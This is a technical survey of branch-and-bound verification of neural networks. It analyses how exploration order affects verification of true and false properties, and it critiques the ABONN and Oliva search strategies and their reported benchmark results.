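- The verifier uses nothing it learned in one branch to close or tighten a subproblem in another.
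- The search finishes.

For the proof, we call a subproblem necessary if it is the root, or if its parent is necessary and has a bound that is not positive. The bounds and the branching rule completely determine the set of necessary subproblems, and the definition doesn't involve the exploration order.

A search never visits a subproblem outside this set, because it creates a child only by splitting the parent, and it splits the parent only if the parent's bound is not positive.

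A finished search also visits every necessary subproblem. Every ancestor of a necessary subproblem has a bound that is not positive, so the verifier cannot close any of them without splitting. Each split adds the next subproblem on the path to the frontier, and the search continues until the frontier is empty. A counterexample cannot end the search early, because a true property has none.

The proof doesn't require bounds to rise from parent to child. The result therefore still holds with the occasional drops that Ren and colleagues recorded in α,β-CROWN, as long as the drops are the same in every exploration order.

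*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses this result to argue that its search order, Oliva, is safe to use on true properties. In its pseudocode, the bound and the choice of ReLU depend only on the split history, the threshold is 0, and the search ends because the number of neurons is finite. The paper claims in one place that Oliva causes no loss of performance on true properties, and in another that it causes no significant loss. The first claim holds for the number of subproblems, but only the second is plausible for running time.

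The running time can differ because some orders take longer per subproblem. *Managing the Search Tree* (Ralphs, 2011), part of the manual for an optimisation solver, gives the time needed to set up each node as a reason to depart from best-first search. Depth-first search keeps this time low.

### What happens when a premise fails

The premise that branches don't share information fails when the verifier learns clauses. Suppose the running example has two more neurons, *c* and *d*, that add nothing to *y*. The branching rule splits *c* first. It then splits *a* and *b* in the half with *c* active, but in the half with *c* inactive it splits *d* before *a* and *b*. Without learned clauses, proving property A takes 17 nodes in any order.

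Suppose the verifier now learns the three short conflicts on *a* and *b* and searches depth-first. If it enters the half with *c* active first, it finds all three conflicts after creating 7 nodes, and they close the other half immediately. If it starts with *c* inactive, it creates 9 nodes. The order now matters because some branches lead to a useful conflict sooner than others. The possible gain is largest when an easy branch produces short conflicts that apply to a hard one.

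Exploration order also affects the bounds when all subproblems share one set of cuts, as in BICCOS. A subproblem can have a tighter relaxation if the verifier bounds it later, so the verifier may close it instead of splitting it. But if the verifier first explores subproblems that yield only long conflicts, the cuts will barely tighten the relaxations.

The premise about the branching rule fails when branching scores change during the run. Optimisation solvers often use pseudocosts, which *Noncommercial Software for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Linderoth and Ralphs, 2004) defines as the increase in the bound per unit of change in a variable. Suppose a variable that must be a whole number has the value 2.25 in the relaxation, and rounding it down to 2 raises the bound by 1. The solver records a pseudocost of 1/0.25 = 4. When the same variable later has the value 5.5, the solver predicts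 that rounding it down to 5 will raise the bound by 2.

Such predictions assume that splitting a variable has a similar effect throughout the tree. A depth-first search collects its first records from one small region, while a best-first search collects them from the subproblems with the weakest bounds. The two searches can therefore choose different splits and build different trees. Either tree could be smaller, since records from one region may predict the effects of splits in another well or poorly.

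The premise about bounds can also fail when a verifier optimises a bound for a limited number of steps, starting from values it found elsewhere. Suppose a subproblem's bound is 3λ − 2, as at the root of the running example, and the verifier raises λ by 0.1 in each of five steps. Starting from 0, it reaches λ = 0.5 and a bound of −0.5, so it has to split. Starting from 0.4, a value left over from the previous subproblem, it reaches λ = 0.9 and a bound of 0.7, which closes the subproblem. The premise still holds if the starting value always comes from the parent, because the bound then depends only on the path.

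A verifier that solves its linear programs to the optimum gets the same bound from any starting point, but it may get a different solution. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, point out that a linear program can have several optimal solutions and that the size of the search tree depends on which one the solver returns. In their setting, one optimal solution may consist of whole numbers and settle the subproblem, while another forces a split. In verification, if the property is true, no solution can settle a subproblem with a negative bound this way. But the choice of solution can still change the tree if the branching rule uses it to pick which neuron to split.

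With a time limit, the premise that the search finishes may not hold. If the other premises hold and every subproblem takes equally long, either every order solves a true property in time or none does. In borderline cases, small differences in speed can change the outcome. A tree of 2,535 subproblems takes 963 seconds at 0.38 seconds each and 1,014 seconds at 0.40, so under a 1,000-second limit one order would finish and the other would not, even though both visit the same tree. When no order finishes, the order still determines the global lower bound at the end of the run.

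### Optimisation and the case for best-first search

For an optimiser, the threshold premise fails even if all the others hold, because it prunes against the lowest value found so far. Suppose the bounds in the previous section's tree belong to a minimisation problem:

```
R  -9
|-- A  -4
|   |-- C  -3
|   `-- D  -1
`-- B  -8
    |-- E  -6
    `-- F  +1
```

The minimum is −5, and the optimiser finds it when it splits E. The children of C, D and E need no further splitting, and no value under A is below −1. Best-first search needs three splits. It splits R, B and E, finds −5, and then discards A because A's bound of −4 is above −5. Depth-first search that enters A first needs six splits, because it splits A, C and D before it finds −5.

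In the lecture slides *Computational Integer Programming*, Ralphs calls a subproblem critical if its bound is better than the optimal value. Every search order has to process the critical subproblems, which in the example are R, B and E. Under mild conditions, best-first search processes only these. Ralphs adds that pure depth-first search would do just as well if the optimal value were known in advance. In the example, an optimiser that started with the value −5 would discard A immediately in either order. A verifier is always in this position because its threshold is set to 0 from the start.

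This difference also makes a mixed strategy less useful in verification. Best-first search finds good solutions late, so some solvers search depth-first until they find a solution, then switch to best-first search to prove that nothing better exists (Linderoth and Ralphs). In verification, the first solution is a counterexample, which ends the search, so the second phase never begins.

Dey and colleagues consider the choice of the next subproblem well understood in optimisation and always take the one with the worst bound. They focus on the branching rule and construct a problem on which one reasonable rule produces exponentially more nodes than another. Under the five premises, too, only better splits or better bounds can shrink the tree for a true property. In optimisation practice, however, the choice of the next subproblem is less settled. Linderoth and Savelsbergh re-tested the known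 search strategies in *A Computational Study of Search Strategies for Mixed Integer Programming* (1999) and reported that their new strategies often did better than those in use.

The theory of best-first search comes largely from pathfinding. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in "Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A*", studied the A-star algorithm, which looks for the shortest path to a goal. It ranks each partial path by its length so far plus an estimate of the remaining length, and extends the path with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining length, the total is a lower bound on the length of every complete path that begins with that partial path, just as a verifier's bound applies to every input in a subproblem.

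Dechter and Pearl proved that best-first search is optimal if the estimates are also consistent, meaning that the total never falls as a path gets longer. Let C be the lowest total of any complete path. Every algorithm guaranteed to find a complete path with total C must expand every node that best-first search can reach through totals strictly below C. The result does not cover nodes whose total equals C, because whether best-first search expands them depends on how it breaks ties.

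The proof starts with an algorithm that skips one of these nodes. It then adds a new goal just below the skipped node, close enough that the path to it costs less than C. The algorithm never reaches the new goal, so it runs exactly as before and returns the more expensive path, which means it wasn't guaranteed to find the cheapest one.

The same reasoning applies to a true property. If a verifier that relies only on bounds stopped while a subproblem with a negative bound was still open, it would not have ruled out a counterexample in that subproblem. So no order could skip one of these subproblems and do less work than the standard orders, which all do the same amount of work.

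Without consistency the result is weaker. Dechter and Pearl give an example in which node A has an estimated remaining cost of 1 and node B has an estimate of 20. B can reach A at a cost of 1. Since neither estimate exceeds the true cost, the remaining cost from A must be at least 19. An algorithm that compares the two estimates can skip A and the many nodes below it, while best-first search relies on A's estimate of 1 and expands them. A verifier does something similar when it uses a conflict from one branch to close another.

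To make the comparison that led to this saving, the algorithm had to expand the second node, which best-first search would have skipped. Dechter and Pearl proved that, apart from certain cases involving ties, if an algorithm skips a node that best-first search must expand, it has to expand some other node that best-first search would skip. This can still reduce the total work, since expanding one extra node may avoid a large subtree.

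Linderoth and Ralphs state that best-first search minimises the number of subproblems. This holds if bounds never fall from parent to child, a condition they omit, but α,β-CROWN's bounds sometimes do fall. Dechter and Pearl analyse a fix in which each node is assigned the highest total on its path so far. A verifier does the same when it replaces a child's bound with its parent's if the child's is lower.

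The results also depend on how costs combine. Dechter and Pearl had found best-first search to be optimal in five situations. In *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, Holte and Zilles re-examined those situations using a more general notion of cost than a sum along a path. Three of the results still held and one did not.

### A single counterexample in a tree of depth 10

When the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so the order matters even if all the premises about bounds and branching hold. For example, suppose the search tree is a full binary tree of depth 10, with 1,023 internal nodes and 1,024 leaves. No subproblem closes early, and the verifier finds a counterexample only at one particular leaf. The verifier bounds each subproblem when removing it from the stack or queue.

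Breadth-first search visits all 1,023 internal nodes before the first leaf, so it visits between 1,024 and 2,047 nodes in total. If the counterexample is equally likely to be at any leaf, the average is 1,535.5.

Depth-first search visits only 11 nodes if it makes the right choice at every level. Each wrong choice makes it search a full subtree that contains no counterexample. A mistake at the root adds 1,023 nodes, one at the next level adds 511, and so on down to a single node at the bottom. These subtrees contain 2,036 nodes in total, so the search visits 11 + 2,036 = 2,047 nodes in the worst case. If the verifier picks each branch at random, it chooses wrongly half the time at each level and visits 11 + 1,018 = 1,029 nodes on average.

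A good guide can therefore avoid many node visits. If it picks the right branch with probability q at each level, depth-first search visits 11 + 2,036(1 − q) nodes on average, or about 215 for q = 0.9. A guide that is right only 40% of the time averages about 1,233 nodes, which is worse than the 1,029 for random choice. The first decision matters most. A guide that is always right at the root and random everywhere else averages 517.5 nodes.

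The search visits at most 2,047 subproblems here, whatever the order. The first half of the proof for true properties also applies to false ones, so a search never visits anything outside the fixed set of necessary subproblems. A bad order can at most delay finding the counterexample until the end of that set.

How much work a guide can save also depends on where the counterexamples are. The table adds two variations of the same tree. In one, each of the 32 subtrees that start at depth 5 has a counterexample at one random leaf. The other has a single counterexample, which the verifier finds as soon as it visits a certain node at depth 3.

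| Where the verifier can find a counterexample | Perfect choices | Depth-first, random choices | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 11 | 1,029 | 1,535.5 |
| One leaf in each of 32 subtrees | 11 | 39.5 | 1,039.5 |
| One node at depth 3 | 4 | 898.5 | 11.5 |

When counterexamples are common, random depth-first search does almost as well as a perfectly guided search. Any choice it makes at the first five levels is correct, because every branch there leads to a counterexample. The most a guide can save falls from 1,018 nodes to 28.5. Breadth-first search hardly benefits from the extra counterexamples, because it still has to visit all the internal nodes first.

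When the verifier can find the counterexample at a shallow node, breadth-first search needs only 8 to 15 node visits, so a perfect guide saves at most 11 of them. Depth-first search can still visit hundreds of deeper nodes if it takes the wrong branch near the root.

If the verifier finds a counterexample at the root, exploration order makes no difference. This may be common in practice. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, without splitting, refuted about 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, so exploration order probably mattered for only a small share of the competition's false properties.

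## Exploring first where a counterexample seems likely

When a property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so it helps to reach a subproblem that contains one early. Two verifiers from 2025, ABONN and Oliva, score each open subproblem by how likely it seems to contain a counterexample, and favour those with high scores. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* introduced the score with ABONN. All five of its authors also worked on Oliva, which Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues present in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

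### How the score works

For an open subproblem,

score = λ × (depth / K) + (1 − λ) × (bound / lowest bound)

The depth is the number of splits on the subproblem's path, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and the bound is the lower bound on the margin. An open subproblem has a negative bound, so dividing it by the lowest bound in the tree gives a number between 0 and 1, and a more negative bound gives a higher score. The lowest bound is normally the root's, since bounds rarely fall from parent to child. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and both verifiers set it to 0.5 by default.

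A closed subproblem scores −∞. If the relaxation's candidate turns out to be a concrete counterexample, the subproblem scores +∞ and the search ends.

The running example's network has two ReLUs, and for Property B the root's bound on the margin is −3.5. After splits on *a* and *b*, two sibling subproblems remain open. Both have *a* active and are at depth 2, so each gets 0.5 from the depth term of its score.

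- With *b* active, the margin's bound is −3.5. The bound term is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the total is 1, the highest possible finite score.
- With *b* inactive, the bound is −0.5. The bound term is 0.5 × 0.5/3.5 = 0.07, and the total is 0.57.

The first subproblem is empty and the second contains the counterexample (2, 2), so the scores rank them in the wrong order. ABONN and Oliva would still find the counterexample immediately, because they check a candidate for every new subproblem and the second one's candidate is (2, 2). But if that candidate had been spurious, they would have favoured the empty subproblem, as best-first search does.

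### What a low bound and a great depth indicate

With a fixed relaxation rule, subproblems with lower bounds tend to have lower true margins, so a very negative bound is some evidence of a violation. But relaxation error also lowers the bound. Suppose one subproblem has a true minimum margin of 1 and an error of 5, while another has a true minimum margin of −1 and an error of 2. Their bounds are −4 and −3, so the bound term gives priority to the first subproblem, even though it is safe and the second contains a counterexample.

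The depth term could correct such mistakes, because a negative bound is less likely to be caused by a loose relaxation after 30 splits than after two. But a deep subproblem usually covers a small part of the input region, and its many split constraints are more likely to contradict each other. Depth also can't rank two new siblings, since they always have the same depth.

A more practical problem is that the two terms are on very different scales. The wide CIFAR-10 network in both papers has 6,244 ReLUs, so with λ = 0.5 each extra level of depth adds 0.00008 to the score. If the bound rises evenly to 0 over 20 levels, each level subtracts 0.025, about 300 times as much. Depth can therefore change the order only of subproblems with almost equal bounds. In the running example, which has two ReLUs, each level adds 0.25. Dividing by the depth of the deepest open subproblem, instead of by K, would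 give λ roughly the same effect in both networks.

### Three ways to use the score

ABONN and the two versions of Oliva all start each round at the root. Each split subproblem stores the highest score among the unsplit subproblems below it. The verifier moves down the tree, choosing one of two children at each level, until it reaches an unsplit subproblem. It splits this subproblem, bounds and scores the children, and updates the stored scores on the way back up. The three methods differ only in how they choose between two children.

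Suppose the example tree from the section on exploration orders comes from a network with 20 ReLUs, and all candidates are spurious. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

```
R  -9
|-- A  -4        0.247
|   |-- C  -3    0.217
|   `-- D  -1    0.106
`-- B  -8        0.469
    |-- E  -6    0.383
    `-- F  +1    closed
```

**Greedy descent.** The first version of Oliva, greedy Oliva, always takes the child with the higher stored score. The stored scores come from the unsplit subproblems below, so this leads to the highest-scoring open subproblem in the whole tree, just as a priority queue sorted by score would. In the example, greedy Oliva splits R, B, E, A, C and D in that order, as best-first search does. With λ = 0, the two methods always follow the same order, apart from ties, provided the lowest bound stays fixed. With λ = 1, greedy Oliva always splits the deepest open subproblem, which is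 close to depth-first search.

**UCB1 tree search.** ABONN borrows its rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its effort on promising branches but keeps returning to the others. The rule, UCB1, picks the child with the highest value of

stored score + c × √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of subproblems in the parent's subtree so far and n is the number in the child's. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has neglected, and ABONN sets c to 0.2.

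After the verifier splits R, A and B get the same bonus, so it picks B for its higher score. Splitting B adds E and F, so the tree now has five subproblems, three of them in B's branch. A's value is 0.247 + 0.359 = 0.606. B's stored score has dropped to E's 0.383, and its bonus is 0.207, for a total of 0.591. ABONN therefore splits A next, whereas greedy Oliva would have continued to E.

This bonus is large compared with the scores. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the scores of two open branches differ by at most slightly more than 0.5. If one child of the root is still unsplit when the tree has about 70 subproblems, its bonus outweighs a difference of 0.5. ABONN therefore cannot leave half of the tree unexplored for long after a bad first choice.

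The second version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, which adds random choices that become rarer as the search continues. The temperature *T* starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round. If the stored scores of two children differ by *d*, then with probability exp(−*d*/*T*) the verifier picks one at random with equal chance. Otherwise it takes the one with the higher score.

Oliva first chooses between A and B in the second round, when T is 0.98 and *d* is 0.222. It tosses a coin with probability 0.80, so it takes the lower-scoring child, A, 40% of the time. For the same difference in scores, that share falls to 27% after 100 rounds and 0.5% after 300. A closed branch has a score of −∞, which makes the probability of a coin toss 0, so the search never enters a closed branch while its sibling is open.

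Many searches finish before the temperature T gets low. Each round splits one subproblem into two, so a tree of 201 subproblems takes 100 rounds and ends with T at about 0.37. In Oliva's experiments, more than half of the trees built by the breadth-first baseline had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems.

### ABONN solves more of the CIFAR-10 problems

The experiment compared ABONN with two other verifiers on 552 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The first verifier searches breadth-first but uses the same bounding method and branching rule as ABONN, so that comparison should show the effect of the search order alone. The second, α,β-CROWN, differs from ABONN in search order, bounding method and branching rule.

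| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| Total solved | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

On the digit networks, ABONN solved 149 problems, slightly fewer than the breadth-first verifier's 154. Its whole advantage comes from CIFAR-10, where it solved 248 of 336 problems and the breadth-first verifier solved 76. These counts are a better guide than the reported speedups, which are inconsistent. The abstract reports a maximum speedup of 24.7 on CIFAR-10, while the results section reports speedups of around 20 to 80.

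The paper also compares running times separately for true and false properties on two of the networks. On the smaller digit network, ABONN was faster on false properties and about equally fast on true ones, as the theory predicts.

On the deep CIFAR-10 network, however, ABONN was also faster on true properties. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* calls this surprising and suggests that the new order led the branching rule to choose better splits. That could happen only if the rule's choices depend on something other than the path to the subproblem, and the paper leaves this to future work. It also infers from the running times that ABONN visited fewer subproblems, but the times could also be explained by the breadth-first program taking longer per subproblem. A count of subproblems would be more informative.

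The choice of c had a smaller effect. In tests on three networks, c = 0.2 did best on two, and c = 0, which removes the bonus, did slightly better on the third. With c = 0, ABONN makes the same choices as greedy Oliva, so the result on the third network gave some support for the simpler rule.

### Oliva's gains and its worst case

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of Oliva on 690 robustness problems, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The breadth-first verifier used the same bounding method and branching rule as Oliva. The researchers also added NeuralSAT to the comparison.

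| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| Total solved | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

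Oliva's gains, like ABONN's, are on CIFAR-10. On the 178 digit problems, the greedy version solved 162, one more than the breadth-first verifier, and the annealing version solved 152. The two versions together solved 550 problems in total, including 11 that annealing solved and greedy missed.

The counts for annealing come from one random run per problem. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the runs five times and found that annealing usually took between half and twice as long as the greedy version. They argue that a user can try again with a different random seed if one run fails. In a separate comparison on 34 false properties, annealing found counterexamples for some harder problems that ABONN failed to solve, but its results combined several runs, while ABONN had only one. The researchers let ABONN run past the time limit on one of the problems, and it still found no counterexample.

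The next table shows Oliva's speedup over the breadth-first verifier, so a value above 1 means Oliva was faster. The first three columns are for the greedy version. The last two give mean speedups, first for the greedy version and then for the annealing version.

| Network | Lowest | Median | Highest | False properties | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.11 | 1.04 | 22.02 | 4.29 / 5.99 | 1.00 / 1.18 |
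| Digits, 4 layers | 0.02 | 1.10 | 5.84 | 1.31 / 1.54 | 1.07 / 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 1.07 | 6.93 | 80.97 | 3.07 / 5.32 | 1.40 / 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.01 | 2.80 | 54.23 | 2.86 / 4.05 | 1.38 / 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.81 | 2.95 | 68.44 | 1.36 / 1.96 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

Across all five networks, the median speedup was 2.21 for the greedy version and 2.18 for annealing. The means were much higher, at 7.27 and 7.57, but a mean of ratios gives large speedups too much weight. If Oliva solves one problem 81 times as fast and takes 50 times as long on another, the mean speedup is about 40.

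The largest speedups come from problems on which the breadth-first verifier ran for about 1,000 seconds, so a speedup of 81 times means that Oliva needed about 12 seconds. If the breadth-first verifier timed out, the true speedup could be higher, because the time it would have needed to finish is unknown.

The lowest ratio, 0.02, means that greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as the breadth-first verifier on one problem. Since runs stopped at 1,000 seconds, the breadth-first verifier must have solved that problem in 25 seconds or less. A shallow counterexample, which breadth-first search finds quickly, could explain this.

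This result conflicts with the abstract's claim that changing the order "will not lead to a performance degradation". Zhang and colleagues are probably right that choosing a subproblem takes almost no time compared with bounding it. But on a false property, exploring the wrong subproblems first can take a lot of time and even keep the verifier from reaching a verdict. The breadth-first verifier solved eight problems that greedy Oliva did not, and 13 that the annealing version did not.

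With the same bounds and the same splits, reordering alone should leave all the speedups on true properties close to 1. Oliva was somewhat slower on the wide CIFAR-10 network, but about 40% to 50% faster on the other two CIFAR-10 networks. On the base network, greedy Oliva was faster on every problem in the comparison, with even the lowest ratio above 1. So either the order changed the branching decisions, as the ABONN paper suggested, or the two programs differed in some other way that affected their speed.

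### Simpler orders do almost as well

Greedy Oliva becomes best-first search at λ = 0 and deepest-first search at λ = 1, so when Zhang and colleagues tested different values of λ, they also compared the new score with these two older ideas. They used 25 problems on the wide CIFAR-10 network and measured the mean speedup over breadth-first search.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
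| Mean speedup | 3.39 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.69 | 4.23 | 4.21 | 4.13 |

All seven settings were at least three times as fast as breadth-first search on average. Always splitting the deepest subproblem gave 88% of the best speedup (4.13 against 4.69), and always splitting the one with the lowest bound gave 72%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from abandoning breadth-first search, and less from combining depth with the bound. The difference between 4.13 and 4.69 may be due to chance, because there were only 25 problems and the speedups vary so much. These problems also come from the same set as the main test, so they are not an independent check on the choice of λ = 0.5.

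The gap between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 is larger than the formula suggests, since on this network λ = 0.2 adds only 0.00003 to the score for each level of depth. This small addition could matter if many open subproblems have nearly the same bound, because the search would then continue down one path instead of switching between paths. If so, best-first search with ties broken in favour of deeper subproblems might do about as well as the full score.

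A test of the annealing schedule also suggests that the score is a weak guide. On the same network, Zhang and colleagues varied how quickly the temperature T falls. When T shrank by 1% to 5% per round, the mean speed relative to the greedy version was between 0.89 and 0.96. The best mean, 1.07, came when T shrank by only 0.1% per round, the setting that followed the score least closely. With that schedule, T is still 0.78 after 250 rounds, and the search takes the lower-scoring child 38% of the time when the scores differ by 0.222. The median was above 1 in every setting, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower means to a few problems on which annealing did badly.

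### An uneven comparison with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

The comparisons with other verifiers are less informative about exploration order because the verifiers also differ in other ways. Oliva bounds subproblems with linear programs based on triangle relaxations, while α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation, and their branching rules differ too. All experiments ran on machines with eight CPU cores, with no mention of a GPU. A GPU could have changed both α,β-CROWN's speed and its effective exploration order.

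Zhang and colleagues kept only problems on which the breadth-first verifier had to split at least once. For each image, they first tried a perturbation size ε of 8/255. If the verifier proved the property without splitting, they tried a larger ε, and if it found a counterexample without splitting, they tried a smaller one. This removes problems on which exploration order could not matter, which is reasonable for comparing orders, but it makes the set unrepresentative of the questions that users ask. The 690 problems also involve only 268 images, so many of the results are not independent.

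The filter also depends on one particular verifier, which checks for a counterexample at the root only by running the network on the relaxation's candidate. A problem on which this candidate is spurious stays in the set, even if a gradient attack would find a real counterexample in seconds. α,β-CROWN can run such an attack before splitting, but the papers don't make clear whether it did so in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues mention an initial attack only for NeuralSAT, and that attack was random.

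In the main result, greedy Oliva solved 262 more CIFAR-10 problems than the breadth-first verifier, but the solved counts don't separate true properties from false ones. If order helps only with false properties, nearly all of the 262 must be false, and an ordinary attack might have refuted many of them without any search tree. If many of them are true, something other than the order must explain why Oliva solved them. Separating the 539 solved problems into true and false properties, and running every verifier after the same initial attack, would help distinguish these cases.

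NeuralSAT's result is some evidence that the false properties were not all easy, because it started with a random attack and still missed 226 problems that greedy Oliva solved. But a random attack is usually weaker than one that follows gradients, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### More counterexamples but fewer proofs

Ren and colleagues later compared Oliva and α,β-CROWN on the 500 problems they used to test BMiner, and reported certified and falsified instances separately.

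| Network | Oliva, certified | Oliva, falsified | α,β-CROWN, certified | α,β-CROWN, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 72 | 7 | 89 | 4 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 39 | 10 | 51 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 69 | 10 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 53 | 8 | 71 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 51 | 9 | 70 | 1 |
| Total | 284 | 44 | 364 | 7 |

Oliva found 37 more counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN produced 80 more proofs. In total, α,β-CROWN solved 371 problems and Oliva solved 328, which reverses the ranking in Oliva's paper. Three of this comparison's four authors also worked on Oliva, so the test is not independent, although they had little reason to make Oliva look bad. The gradient-based version of BMiner certified 373 problems and falsified 12.

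The difference in proofs probably comes from the bounding methods, not the search order. The difference in counterexamples fits Oliva's purpose, but the order may not be the only cause. A total of seven here is strikingly low given how many properties α,β-CROWN refuted in the 2026 competition. The problems may have been resistant to attacks, or the attack may have been turned off.

These counts also make the gains in Oliva's paper harder to interpret. Oliva falsified 27 of the 300 CIFAR-10 problems here (9%), while in its own paper the extra problems it solved made up 51% of the CIFAR-10 set. The two sets may contain very different shares of false properties, but the contrast is another reason to want separate counts of verified and falsified problems.

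The verifiers complement each other when a user doesn't know whether a property is true. No property can have both a correct proof and a correct counterexample, so α,β-CROWN's 364 proofs and Oliva's 44 counterexamples cover 408 different problems. Running both would therefore have solved at least 37 more problems than α,β-CROWN alone, but would have required a second run on each problem that the first left open.

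### Other ways to choose a promising branch

The score uses only depth and the lower bound, but other information could help. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Guo and colleagues that verifies image classifiers by treating each wrong label as a separate subproblem, starting with the labels most similar to the correct one. If only one misclassification is possible, this order makes the verifier less likely to check it last. A 2025 tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE presents the score as useful for reusing earlier verification results after someone has repaired a network or reduced its numerical precision.

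A verifier could also learn from past runs where to search. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, trained a policy for Marabou that picks a ReLU and which of its two states to try first. In a depth-first search, the choice of state determines which child the verifier enters first, so the policy has limited control over exploration order. The policy uses each undecided ReLU's bounds and its scores under existing branching rules, along with the current depth, the number of undecided ReLUs and the number of splits so far.

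The training combined imitation of existing branching rules with trial and error. After the verifier finishes everything below a split, the policy receives a penalty equal to the number of splits made there divided by the maximum that could have been needed. With 10 undecided ReLUs, a full tree has 1,023 splits, so finishing after 31 gives a penalty of about 0.03. A proof normally has to finish both children in either order, so the policy can learn from this penalty which child to enter first mainly when the property is false and the search can stop at a counterexample.

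Swisa and Katz tested the policy on 180 safety problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 3,000 robustness problems about one of those networks, after training on about 5% of each set. It solved more problems than Marabou's built-in rules and reduced the average time by between 5.9% and 56.2%, depending on the comparison. The results don't separate the benefit of picking better ReLUs from that of entering the right child first. All the rules in the comparison used the same existing heuristic for the first three splits, so the policy didn't affect the top of the tree, where a bad choice can waste the most time.

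Mattick and Mutschler (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Node Selection in Branch-and-Bound*, studied the choice of subproblem more directly, but for general optimisation. They trained a graph neural network that uses the whole search tree to assign each open subproblem a probability of being selected next. Their training also accounts for how long a subproblem takes to evaluate, which neither ABONN nor Oliva's score does. Although they trained the policy only on artificial travelling-salesman problems, it narrowed the gap between the best solution and the global bound on several other kinds of problem under strict time limits. A verifier would need a different training goal, because narrowing that gap helps verification only if it produces a counterexample or a proof.

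## Stopping at a concrete counterexample

When a property is false, exploring the right subproblem first helps only if the verifier also tests an input there that violates the property. One such input disproves the property, so the search can stop even if thousands of subproblems are still open. Proving a true property requires closing every leaf.

A counterexample is also much easier to check than a proof. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it is a single image of 3,072 numbers, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Checking a proof requires confirming that every leaf of the tree is closed and that the leaves cover the whole input region.

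### The two tests

A candidate is a concrete counterexample if it passes two tests:

1. It lies in the allowed input region. In a robustness question, every pixel must be within ε of its original value.
2. The real network's output violates the property, so the margin at that input is 0 or less.

The verifier should apply both tests to the exact numbers it will report, because rounding an input before saving it can move a pixel out of range or change the output.

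A negative lower bound is not a counterexample, because it doesn't come from running the network on an input. Even a very negative bound can be a false alarm. In a worked example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, the root has a bound of −2.1, but its candidate counterexample is spurious. Two levels down, a subproblem with a bound of −1.4 yields a real counterexample. The root's region also contains that input, so the spurious candidate did not show that the region was free of counterexamples.

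Neither test checks the split constraints, so a candidate that passes both refutes the property even if it lies outside the subproblem the verifier was working on.

The candidate can come from an empty subproblem. In the earlier variant of the running example with output *b* − *a*, bound propagation without multipliers finds a minimum of −9 at (2, 2) in the empty leaf where both ReLUs are active. The real network outputs −4 there, so the bound is far too low, but if the property requires the output to stay above −3.5, (2, 2) is still a genuine counterexample.

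*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a search loop that stops when it finds a concrete counterexample. Before bounding a subproblem, the verifier looks for a counterexample to the original question, without any split constraints.

### Candidates from the relaxation

When a verifier computes a bound, it also finds the input where the relaxation reaches its minimum. It can check whether this input is a counterexample by running the network on it once. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for counterexamples this way.

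This is enough to refute property B at the root. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −*s*/8 on the margin, and this bound is lowest at (2, 2). The real margin there is −0.5, so (2, 2) is a counterexample and the run ends before the first split.

Interval bounds take slightly more work because no single input gives *y* = −7. The verifier can instead test two inputs, one that gives *a* = 4 and one that gives *b* = 3. The first is (2, 2), which is the counterexample. The second is (−2, −2), which is spurious because its margin is 0.5.

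Bound propagation produces candidate counterexamples at corners of the input box, because a linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner. Each pixel in the candidate is therefore at one end of its allowed range. ReLU splits don't shrink the box, so the verifier keeps testing corners of the same box and can miss a violation in the interior. Input splits create smaller boxes with new corners, and a linear program that includes the split constraints can have its minimum away from the corners.

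### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack looks for a counterexample by moving an input in the direction that lowers the real network's margin. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed input. It repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and moves any input value that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If it gets stuck, it restarts from another random input.

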